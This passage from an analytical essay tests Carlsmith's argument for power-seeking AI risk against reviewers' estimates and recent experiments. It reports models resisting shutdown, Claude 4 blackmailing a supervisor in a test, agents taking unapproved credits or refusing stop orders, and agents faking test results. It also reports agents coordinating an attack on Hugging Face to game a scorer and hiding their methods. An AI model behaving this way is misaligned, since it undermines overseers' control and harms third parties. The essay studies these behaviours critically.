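All of these numbers are rough. Carlsmith says his central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

If a premise is true by definition, everyone who understands the definitions should give it a probability near 1, whatever they think about AI. The Catastrophe premise comes closest to this. Thorstad and Kokotajlo both give it 98 percent, although Kokotajlo's overall estimate is more than three million times as high as Thorstad's. Carlsmith, Levinstein, Nanda, Lifland and Soares all give it at least 90 percent.

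But other readers didn't treat the premise as definitional. The superforecasters' median probability for it is 40 percent, and Aschenbrenner's is 50. Tarsney, who gives 80, thinks it plausible that in some of these futures humans should have given the systems power and didn't. One would expect this kind of disagreement about a partly moral premise.

Power-Seeking fails the test completely, with answers from 10 to 95 percent. The reviewers seem to have noticed the forecasts that it contains.

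Comparing people on one premise at a time can mislead, because large differences on individual premises can cancel out when the premises are combined. The anonymous engineer gives Alignment Difficulty 80 percent and Power-Seeking 10 percent, while Garfinkel gives them 15 and 50 percent. Given the earlier premises, the engineer's probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent, and Garfinkel's is 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent.

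Different definitions of an unsafe system would produce this pattern. But the two also gave different factual reasons. The engineer expects early warnings and people's responses to them to prevent expensive failures, and Garfinkel expects training to remove most of the tendency to seek power. The close match may therefore be a coincidence.

### Why the numbers are only suggestive

A probability near 1 can come from a strong factual belief. Soares gives Incentives 100 percent and Disempowerment 95 percent, and neither premise is true by definition. Wallace gives Power-Seeking 95 percent, perhaps because he thinks it nearly follows from Alignment Difficulty, or because he thinks companies are careless.

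A premise can have a middling probability even if part of it is true by definition. If one part has a probability of 1 and the other has a probability of 0.65, the whole premise has a probability of 0.65. Power-Seeking can therefore contain a claim that is true by definition, and readers couldn't detect it from the probabilities people assign to the premise.

Some readers also weren't sure what they were estimating. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he was unclear what "permanent disempowerment" covered. His test case was the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains run the economy. He could see arguments for and against saying that humanity had lost power in that world. Carlsmith replied that the answer depends on whether the emulations are human and, if not, on how far people intended the change.

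One superforecaster gave different forecasts for two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them for his spreadsheet, so the figure there isn't a forecast under either definition. Another reviewer, an academic computer scientist, gave the Catastrophe premise a probability far below 0.1 percent, perhaps after misreading it.

The answers aren't independent of Carlsmith's, because the reviewers had read his report and knew his numbers. Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, accepted Carlsmith's figures for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. But he told Open Philanthropy that the vast majority of his 40 percent for Alignment Difficulty was for systems that are "subtly misaligned". He and Carlsmith gave this premise the same probability but expected quite different systems.

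Aschenbrenner's last two answers come closest in these reviews to a real case of mixed definitions. He gives Disempowerment 20 percent and explains that he is mostly counting only *catastrophic* disempowerment. If he counted only that, Catastrophe would be nearly true by definition and should get close to 100 percent, but he gives it 50. He seems to mix the definitions as in the last row of the table with the 1,000 futures, which makes the total too low. Correcting this would double his overall estimate from about 0.5 to about 1 percent.

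It may not be a mistake, though, because he has two reasons for the 50 percent. He expects people to stop takeovers by badly misaligned systems, so the takeovers that succeed would mostly involve subtle flaws. His example is a system that maximises economic output and neglects opera. He can't use this reason again if he has already left such takeovers out of Disempowerment.

Aschenbrenner's other reason is that AI systems might have better values than humans. This could justify 50 percent by itself, provided that by "catastrophic" he meant only that the misalignment wasn't subtle. He acknowledged that he would have given Catastrophe a lower probability if he had counted more of the subtle cases under Disempowerment.

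### Does multiplying many stages make the answer too low?

A cautious reader may hesitate to assign a probability of 1, even to a premise that is true by definition. If such a reader uses the strong definition in the example with 1,000 futures and gives the second step 0.8 to be safe, the total falls from 0.09 to 0.072. The total falls even though the 0.8 doesn't reflect doubt about any fact.

Soares's broader objection to Carlsmith's method is what he calls the "multi-stage fallacy". If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, they will give each one a probability of something like 50 percent. The product of n such probabilities is about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

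Soares thinks the later probabilities should often be extreme. If a forecaster lists a series of surprising events and the first two happen, they have probably understood something that makes the rest likely too. Soares's example of the fallacy is statistician Nate Silver's low estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver reached by multiplying the probabilities of several stages. If Trump was simply a very effective campaigner, as Carlsmith suggests in his reply, that one fact made every stage more likely.

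Carlsmith answers that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and shortly afterwards getting hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying is the right way to estimate the probability of such a claim. He thinks a good argument should have as many steps as there are separate uncertainties, and that a single cause connecting several steps should be its own premise. He doubts anyone could state the case for AI risk in fewer than about three premises. In his report he also warns that squeezing an argument into very few premises can hide how many things have to be true.

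He grants part of the objection. He told Soares that he was thinking of revising his probability for Disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may overlap with worlds of full disempowerment more than he had allowed.

Soares also suggests turning the argument around, so that survival is the outcome that requires several conditions. Suppose that humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is technically fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone who wanted to look uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent (not Soares's own estimates), which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith finds this helpful, but points out that the result depends mainly on the claim that survival requires all three. People might survive with less than 20 years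 to prepare, so that claim can't have a probability of 1.

Two of the overall estimates fit Soares's suspicion. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44 percent, but his overall figure is 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their median for all six premises together is 1 percent. This is weak evidence of a bias, because Kokotajlo's overall figure may include other routes to catastrophe, and a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Lifland's and Tarsney's overall figures match their products almost exactly, as they would if both had simply multiplied their probabilities.

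Splitting an argument into stages can't change the correct probability of its conclusion, for the same reason that redefining "misaligned" can't. If every conditional probability is correct, six premises and three premises give the same result for the same event. Soares's objection is therefore about how people choose the probabilities, and it is strongest for steps that are true by definition. Such a step has a probability of 1, so assigning it a lower number can only make the estimate worse, and any doubt belongs on the factual claims.

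## What do experiments on present AI systems show about the claims that definitions cannot settle?

The largest factual claim left in Carlsmith's argument is that AI systems with faulty objectives go on to seek power on a large scale. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026. A serious incident in July 2026, which was not part of any experiment on power-seeking, is better evidence than most of these tests.

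Behaviour fully supports the claim only if nobody intended it, it came from the system's objectives rather than a mistake, it was an attempt to gain or keep power, and it did a great deal of damage. Researchers often report behaviour that meets one or two of these conditions under a name that suggests all four.

### Models that kept working after a shutdown warning

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

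The researchers had told the models to finish the problems, which a shutdown would have prevented, so the models' resistance may not have been self-preservation. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3. Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent of runs. Its rate dropped to 2 percent only after they told it that shutting down mattered more than any other instruction.

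A team at Google DeepMind then checked whether unclear instructions explained the resistance. It disappeared in all three leading models they tested once they told the models exactly what to do to allow the shutdown. It also disappeared when they said they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. Self-preservation should have made the models resist more in that case, so the result is evidence against that explanation.

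Thorstad adds that the results come from a single task, that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model out of thirteen. He accepts that the results support the weak claim that some shutdown resistance occurs in some situations, but he denies that much can be inferred from them about systems whose actions would cause a catastrophe.

In another well-known test from 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This was an attempt to stay in operation by harmful means. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the researchers had closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and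 put it under strong pressure, which the researchers' own supplementary material acknowledges. The test therefore shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but gives little idea of how often one would.

### Labels that assume the answer

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compare research on "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to be forming sentences until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs.

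They think that some AI researchers similarly read intentions into behaviour that has duller explanations. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted unexpected moves as a form of hacking, since a model might be making them to confuse its opponent. It might also just be playing badly. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the charge against o3, which tried to tamper with the game itself in 74 percent of matches.)

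Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a model that is instructed to recommend dessert A, but also has information that dessert B is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would consider this a threat to humanity. They argue that many shutdown experiments have the same structure, with one instruction to finish a task at all costs and another to shut down. A researcher could test this by running both versions. If models waver as often over dessert as over shutdown, then "avoiding shutdown" describes the experiment's cover story, and the researcher has learned only how models handle conflicting instructions.

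They also expect the objection that a system can be both following instructions and scheming. They reply that if the behaviour is only instruction-following, the word "scheming" isn't warranted. To the objection that anecdotes are good enough when the worst case is so bad, they reply with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and people can tell which only by checking whether it keeps happening.

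None of this shows that the behaviour is harmless, since a model that blackmails somebody because of a badly written prompt has still blackmailed them. The critique is about what caused the behaviour, and so about what the same model would do in other situations.

More recent studies still have this problem. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which an AI agent has a harmless short task and, in some versions, a long-term goal such as preserving itself. They found that giving the agent an explicit long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming. But Carlsmith's argument needs training to produce such goals when nobody wants them, and an experiment that writes the goal into the prompt can't test that. Ruan and colleagues also saw some scheming without being given a long-term goal in the scenario, but they had kept only scenarios in which at least one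 model schemed, so their rates don't measure how common scheming is.

Other researchers at the UK AI Security Institute changed their vocabulary in response to the critique. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", because "misaligned" suggests that the model has different values from people. They think different values are one likely explanation for such behaviour among several.

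One of their scenarios shows why the choice matters. A user asks an AI assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models often failed to send it when the assistant's goals conflicted with the user's, and almost never failed when there was no conflict. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification, which might be a sensible response to a tense situation rather than a sign that they put their own goals first.

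### How often do agents take a forbidden shortcut?

Some newer experiments give agents ordinary office work rather than dramatic scenarios. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) sets up seven such tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involve using an account with higher privileges or interfering with the controls that would end a job.

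Each of ten models attempted every task in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The versions differ from a baseline in one respect at a time, so they are more informative than the total. Each version had 210 runs. (The counts for the vague and permitted versions below follow from the percentage differences in the paper.)

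| Version | Shortcut taken, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Same, but the official route is blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows come closest here to directly testing instrumental reasoning. Permission is the same in both, but agents took the shortcut far more often when it helped. The result could easily have been different, and it supports the idea that usefulness affects what agents do.

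But in these two rows the shortcut was allowed, so taking it wasn't unintended and therefore wasn't misaligned in Carlsmith's sense. Removing those 18 cases and the 14 with vague rules leaves 54 in which an agent did something the rules clearly forbade. In most of those, the agent had no permitted way to finish the task. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

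Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call all of this "instrumentally convergent behaviour", but say that the phrase describes a type of action, whatever caused it. They also say that the results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. They found no direct evidence of agents planning strategically against their users.

### What counts as power-seeking in a server room?

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them routine maintenance jobs. They defined power-seeking as trying to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. Across 2,800 tasks, their corrected estimates of the power-seeking rate ranged from 0 percent for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check the method, they also told one model to seek power, and the AI judge that scored the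 transcripts flagged all of those runs.

Half the runs included a threat that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. If self-preservation drives power-seeking, this threat should have increased it. The uncorrected rate was 2 percent with no special conditions and 1 percent with the threat alone, but the numbers are too small to conclude much from the difference.

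Azarm and colleagues' definition does not refer to objectives, which affects how to interpret the numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that its pass rate was just under 70 percent and went back to repair tasks it had failed, saying openly that it was doing so. Azarm and colleagues describe this as strong signs of self-preservation, but a conscientious employee might do the same before a performance review, and the users presumably wanted the tasks to work. Gemini 2.5 Pro would finish a task, see the name of the next one on a list and start on it, inventing the instructions. This behaviour was unintended, but it looks much more like confusion than ambition, and Azarm and colleagues concede that such hallucinations raised the model's score.

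Azarm and colleagues' headline figure for power-seeking also excludes models' refusals to abandon their work, even though the paper's definition of power-seeking includes resisting oversight. In the middle of a run, the researchers sent the model a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. The researchers scored these refusals separately, as "resistance to goal modification". Including them would have made the headline figure many times higher.

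It may well have been right not to count these refusals to stop as power-seeking. Claude argued that the alert was an outsider's attempt to trick it, and GPT-5.2 demanded proof that it was genuine. If those were the real reasons, the models refused because of a false belief about who was giving the order, not because of a faulty objective. The choice of whether to count such refusals determines whether the results are summarized as "power-seeking is rare" or "leading models often refuse to stop", and neither summary shows whether the objectives were at fault.

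### Do models care whether misbehaviour would work?

An agent that seeks power as a means to a goal should stop seeking it when it wouldn't help. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this, among other things, in a study with preregistered research questions. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, and varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Six features, such as a threat to replace the model, were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

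The two groups explained about equal amounts of the unsanctioned behaviour. When giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goals and people's, had a clear effect, it was the expected one in 92 percent of cases. But whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, and were perhaps responding to whatever stood out in the story.

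This fits poorly with the 17 cases against 1 in *Instrumental Choices*. One possible reason is that Järviniemi and colleagues described the threats and conflicts at length but mentioned only subtly whether an action would work, so the models may have missed it. Another is that an agent with an assigned job may give much more weight to finishing it than to goals that a scenario merely suggests. Nobody has yet run an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

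Järviniemi and colleagues also had to revise their scenarios until some misbehaviour appeared, because the first versions typically produced none. This can create false findings. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall simply because they tuned the scenario with the threat in it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning on random mixtures of features, but they warn that their results may still not carry over to ordinary use.

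### Does more reinforcement learning make it worse?

An older reply to the classic arguments is that language models imitate people and so don't single-mindedly maximise anything. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) made this argument but warned that newer training might make models behave less like people. Developers had begun to train "reasoning" models by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check.

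In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied how this kind of training affected one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The prompts came from InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark covering topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged whether each answer expressed power-seeking reasoning.

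In the earliest copy of the model, 25 percent of answers contained power-seeking talk. Training on preferences between answers raised this to 38 percent before reinforcement learning began. The figure reached 46 percent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 percent by the end. So power-seeking talk in this model didn't rise steadily with more reinforcement learning, although a simple version of the argument predicts that it would.

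The benchmark measures only what a model writes about a scenario, though, and Alparslan and colleagues say that a positive score doesn't establish a corresponding goal. The height of the peak is doubtful because a second judge agreed with the first on 69 percent of answers on average but only 55 percent at the peak. The model is also far weaker than the ones people worry about.

### The attack on Hugging Face

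In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. It had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

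The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined the attack because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help their peers. Many also tried to hide from the scorer how they had obtained their answers.

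The agents' behavior was clearly unintended, and it was power-seeking on any reasonable definition, because they gained control of somebody else's computers. Nobody had written a scenario to tempt them into it. The behavior also fits the idea of power as a means, since activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and they had learned little about the scorer from the access.

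The objectives are harder to judge. OpenAI wanted agents that solve problems but got agents that wanted a passing score, a textbook faulty objective. But the agents already had a way to get the answers. They attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. If someone had corrected this belief, they would probably have submitted the stolen answers and left Hugging Face alone. So the faulty objective explains the cheating, but the attack also required a false belief. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so each agent's desire for a passing score can't be the whole explanation.

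The damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Carlsmith's premise concerns deployed systems, so a strict reader could say that the case doesn't count.

The attack did at least reach a real company, which none of the benchmarks did.

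Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes a separate incident that OpenAI also classed as misalignment, in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. Fortune (2026) explains misalignment here as an AI system failing to follow human intentions, a weak definition that would also cover an honest mistake. A long list of such incidents would show that systems often do things nobody wanted, but each incident would still need sorting by cause, which the public record rarely allows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes in its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that companies often publish too little about an incident for outsiders to grade it easily.

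METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a few months before the attack. METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to finish. It knew of no egregious acts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July attack was much larger than these findings would suggest, but the agents sought access for a few days to pass a test, so it doesn't clearly contradict the finding about long-term power.

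| Case | Unintended? | Due to faulty objectives? | Power-seeking? | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown tests | Clearly so only after an instruction to comply | Doubtful, since clearer instructions removed most of it | Only in the sense of staying switched on | No |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | In 54 of 86 cases, clearly | Not tested | Yes, on a small scale | No |
| Azarm and colleagues | Mostly | Sometimes confusion instead | Sometimes | No |
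| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Largely, with help from a false belief | Yes | Serious, but far below a trillion dollars |

### What would count against the claim?

Low rates of power-seeking in tests don't rule out practical PS-misalignment, because a single lapse is enough to make a system practically PS-misaligned. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*. If the runs were independent, a model with a true rate of 1.8 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of taking none, because 0.982^168 ≈ 0.05. These benchmarks therefore can't show that a widely used model is safe by that standard. They are better evidence against the strong claim, because the lapses they find are small.

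A more informative result would be finding a system that has a faulty objective and identifies power as a way to achieve it, but does not seek power. Researchers would have to establish the objective from evidence other than whether the system seeks power.

*SysAdmin* comes close to an example. GPT-5 mini often cheated on its tests, in one case by building a fake program that gave the expected outputs. Its average score for this kind of cheating was about eleven times its score for power-seeking. Its behavior was apparently directed more at passing the tests than at doing the work, and it seldom tried to gain power. But it could cheat without any extra power, so gaining more would have helped it little.

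In the budget task, GPT-5.5 declined to take credits that would have helped it, but nobody has shown that its objectives were faulty. An experiment could test both conditions by picking models that demonstrably cheat and giving them tasks where cheating requires access they aren't allowed to have. If most of them didn't take the access, even with a good chance of success, this would be strong evidence against the claim. If they took it, but much less often when it was useless, this would be strong evidence for the claim.

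The Hugging Face records may already contain part of the answer. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in, but Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board. Other agents may have received impossible tasks, looked for a way through and given up without trying to break into anything, which would count against the claim. To find out how strong the tendency is, one would need to know how many agents had impossible tasks in total and what those outside the sample did.

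## What would an honest statement of the argument look like?

Experiments on AI agents, and the argument they are supposed to test, would be easier to interpret if everyone who wrote about "power-seeking" meant the same thing by it. A writer can take six steps to show readers what still needs evidence.

1. Write down each definition once, and don't change it.
2. Replace each defined word with its definition wherever the word occurs.
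3. Split each premise into parts, and mark every part as definitional, factual or moral.
4. Say in ordinary words what the factual and moral parts claim.
5. Name the evidence for each claim, and check that it concerns that claim and not a similar one.
6. State separately any assumption that systems of the defined kind will exist.

Carlsmith's text sometimes allows two readings, so Step 1 requires some choices. In the table below, an APS system knows enough to spot a useful way of gaining power but might not take it. A single unauthorised backup copy can count as misaligned power-seeking. Humanity's potential means the expected value of its future. A "bid for control" means an attempt to gain or keep power that the designers didn't intend and that comes from the system's objectives. Readers can use stronger definitions if they apply them in every row.

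| Premise | True by definition | Remaining claim | Kind | Main support so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Nothing | People will be able to build, at an affordable price, planners that beat the best humans at work like hacking or research and that understand what power would do for them. | Factual | Forecasts of AI progress |
| Incentives | Nothing | Such planners will be the best or cheapest way to get valuable work done, or hard to avoid building. | Factual | The usefulness of planning in human work |
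| Alignment Difficulty | Nothing | Planners that never make a bid for control in use will be much harder to build than ones that do but look worth using. | Factual | Cases where training produced the wrong goals, and arguments about deception |
| Power-Seeking | Unsafe systems make at least one bid for control once in use. | People will use such systems, and the bids will do over a trillion dollars of damage. | Factual | Arguments about competition and recklessness, but no case near this scale |
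| Disempowerment | Nothing | The bids will add up until nearly all humans have lost power for good. | Factual | Comparisons with other species, and arguments about how hard containment would be |
| Catastrophe | Humans no longer decide their own future. | What the AI systems do next will make the future worth far less. | Factual and moral | Brief arguments that AI systems won't adopt good goals just because they are good |

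### Checking the evidence and the assumptions

The last column is hard to fill in because evidence often concerns something slightly different from the claim. For Possibility, Carlsmith lists three forecasts. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used a model to estimate a probability of more than 65 percent for "transformative AI" by 2070. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 54 percent probability to machines matching human intelligence by 2040. In a 2017 survey, experts gave a median probability of more than 30 or more than 50 percent, depending on the question, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066.

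None of these is a forecast of APS systems. The survey results also depend heavily on wording. The experts gave only 3 or 10 percent to "full automation of labor" by the same year, though it sounds like nearly the same thing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are more direct evidence for Possibility than these forecasts, since they planned an attack on a real company and sought access for a specific purpose.

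The case for Incentives rests mostly on how people work. Running a company or a laboratory takes planning, so AI systems that do these jobs will probably plan too. Carlsmith warns that such predictions have a poor record. He says the self-driving cars of 2021 worked without much broad understanding of what is going on, though people might have expected them to need it.

Step 6 makes explicit the assumption that somebody will release an unsafe system. This assumption has no premise of its own. It is part of the Power-Seeking premise, in the words "some deployed APS systems", next to the part that is true by definition.

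### The argument without its special words

Here is the argument without the words "aligned", "misaligned" or "power". It concerns the period up to 2070, and each step assumes the ones before it.

1. People will be able to build, at a price somebody will pay, AI systems that beat the best humans at work like research, hacking or persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and they will understand what control over people, money and machines would do for them. (Factual)
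2. Building such systems will be the best or cheapest way to do a lot of work that people want done, or people will find it hard to avoid building them. (Factual)
3. It will be much easier to build systems that look worth using but will at some point try to get or keep control of money, computers, people or other widely useful things, against their designers' intentions and because they are pursuing the wrong goals, than to build systems that never will. (Factual)
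4. People will put some of the unsafe systems to use. (Factual)
5. The systems' attempts to get or keep control will together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. (Factual)
6. People will fail to contain the problem, and nearly all humans will permanently lose their say in what happens. (Factual)
7. The AI systems will then use the world for purposes that have little to do with what humans care about. (Factual)
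8. That future would be much worse than the ones humans could otherwise have had. (Moral)

Step 3 already describes the unsafe systems as ones that will try to take control, so the argument has no separate step for that claim. Steps 4 and 5 were originally one premise, and steps 7 and 8 were another. A reader who thinks AI systems might run the world well can now reject step 7, while someone who accepts the forecast but doesn't mind the result can reject step 8.

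The extra steps don't change the overall probability if the probabilities of steps 4 and 5 multiply to what a reader would have given Power-Seeking, and those of steps 7 and 8 multiply to what the reader would have given Catastrophe.

"Power" is the hardest of the three words to replace. Carlsmith defines it by what it does, so a strict substitution would put "the type of thing that helps many agents pursue many objectives" into step 3. A list of money, computers and people is much easier to check, but it would miss a resource nobody has thought of yet. The words "other widely useful things" include such a resource, but they are somewhat vague.

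### Carnap's way of dividing a theory

Rudolf Carnap worked on a similar problem in physics. Physicists can't define "electromagnetic field" purely in terms of what people see and feel. They introduce the term through laws that both give it meaning and predict what people will observe. Carl Hempel doubted that anyone could separate these two functions. Carnap presented a solution in a 1959 lecture, first published as *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (ed. Psillos, 2000).

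The solution uses the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea of replacing a theory's special term with a variable and saying that something fits the description. For example, a very small theory about AI systems could be written as T(M), where M stands for "misaligned".

- **The theory, T(M):** Every system that hides its errors in testing is misaligned, and every misaligned system will copy itself without permission if it gets the chance.
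- **Its Ramsey sentence, ∃X T(X):** There is some property X such that every system that hides its errors in testing has X, and every system with X will copy itself without permission if it gets the chance.
- **Its Carnap sentence, ∃X T(X) → T(M):** If there is such a property, then being misaligned is such a property.

Together, the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are logically equivalent to the theory, so the division loses nothing. But evidence affects only the Ramsey sentence. Suppose engineers find a system that hid its errors in testing and later had a good chance to copy itself but didn't. The Ramsey sentence is then false, but the Carnap sentence is still true because it only gives a rule for using the word "misaligned" *if* there is a property of the right kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* explains, a Carnap sentence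 implies nothing about observable things beyond what logic alone guarantees.

In this example, the Ramsey sentence is equivalent to "every system that hides its errors in testing will copy itself without permission if it gets the chance". Few people would accept this without evidence, but they might have accepted each half of the original theory because it sounded like part of what "misaligned" means.

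Ramsey's method gives the same result as substitution when a word has a full definition, so "APS system" doesn't need it. The method is more useful for a word like "objective", which Carlsmith leaves partly to intuition. His argument assumes that training gives a system objectives, that these guide its choices, and that they carry over to new situations. In Ramsey's form, this becomes the claim that something in the system is shaped by training, guides its choices, and stays much the same when its situation changes. The word "objective" makes this assumption easy to miss, but it could be false. A system might have one set of habits for writing code and another for answering emails, with nothing that connects them.

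### Where the method strains

Carnap's method requires a line between the terms to replace and the terms to keep. He kept words for things people can observe, like "blue" and "warmer than", but he admitted that the exact line was somewhat arbitrary. For example, "virus" was a theoretical term until better instruments made viruses observable. The philosopher David Lewis suggested keeping the "old" words, which people already understand when they first meet the theory.

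Lewis's version suits the argument about AI better because people can't observe an intention the way they observe a colour. But the old words that remain in the Ramsey sentence after the special terms are removed can be vague too. "Intended", "plan" and "harm" all have borderline cases. If nobody can say whether a robot's designers intended what it did after an asteroid impact, rearranging the definitions won't help. The writer has to decide such cases in advance or accept that some claims will be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

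Carnap also divided a whole theory at once, and he doubted that one could label its laws one by one as definitional or factual. The table of six premises is an attempt to do this, which is possible only because Carlsmith defines most of his special terms separately. The method itself is also disputed. Raatikainen (2011) argues in *On Carnap Sentences* that the Carnap sentence doesn't capture the definitional part of a theory.

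Carnap wanted physicists to keep their special terms. He pointed out that reporting yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara in Ramsey's form would require reciting the entire theory of temperature first. Likewise, people can go on saying "misaligned" in conversation, but they need the long form when they estimate a probability or cite an experiment.

### The 2023 evidence review

In October 2023, Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* restated parts of Carlsmith's argument as smaller claims that people could check separately. For example, it separates goal misgeneralisation from *specification gaming*, in which a system learns the goal its designers specified, but they specified the wrong one.

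This division lets Hadshar reach a different verdict on each claim. The evidence for specification gaming was strong, with more than 70 examples in one database. Some came from systems in real use, such as a 2019 healthcare system that estimated how sick patients were from the cost of their care. It rated Black patients as healthier than they were because hospitals had spent less on them.

The evidence for goal misgeneralisation was weaker, because every example came from a demonstration. Hadshar also notes that a system with the wrong goal may simply work badly. For example, one system learned to treat a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion as a sign of cancer, so it would do poorly on more varied photographs. People are unlikely to deploy systems that fail like this, but step 3 requires the unsafe systems to look worth using.

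For power-seeking, Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments but no convincing real-world example. The attack on Hugging Face has since changed the second finding. Calling the conceptual arguments strong looks too generous, because that judgment relies on Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence and on theorems like Turner's, and neither shows that real systems will pursue what is useful to them.

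Hadshar's smaller claims are easier to test than Carlsmith's premises, but they are often different claims. Carlsmith asks whether a system understands what power would do for it. Hadshar asks whether a system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could easily know one without the other. Hadshar's "goal-directed" systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, which Carlsmith doesn't require, and her claim about power-seeking has no threshold for damage. She has no counterpart to Carlsmith's Incentives premise.

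One of Hadshar's headings, that some AI systems will be "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk", would also fail step 1 of the procedure. The more detailed claim under it requires only that they do many important tasks at least as well as humans. Evidence that AI systems do many jobs well supports the detailed claim, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence for the heading.

### Carlsmith's 2025 definitions

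Carlsmith took a different approach in the introduction to his series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. He first describes AI systems that behave badly until humans lose control of civilisation, and then names the problem of avoiding this, so a reader who dislikes the name still knows what he is worried about.

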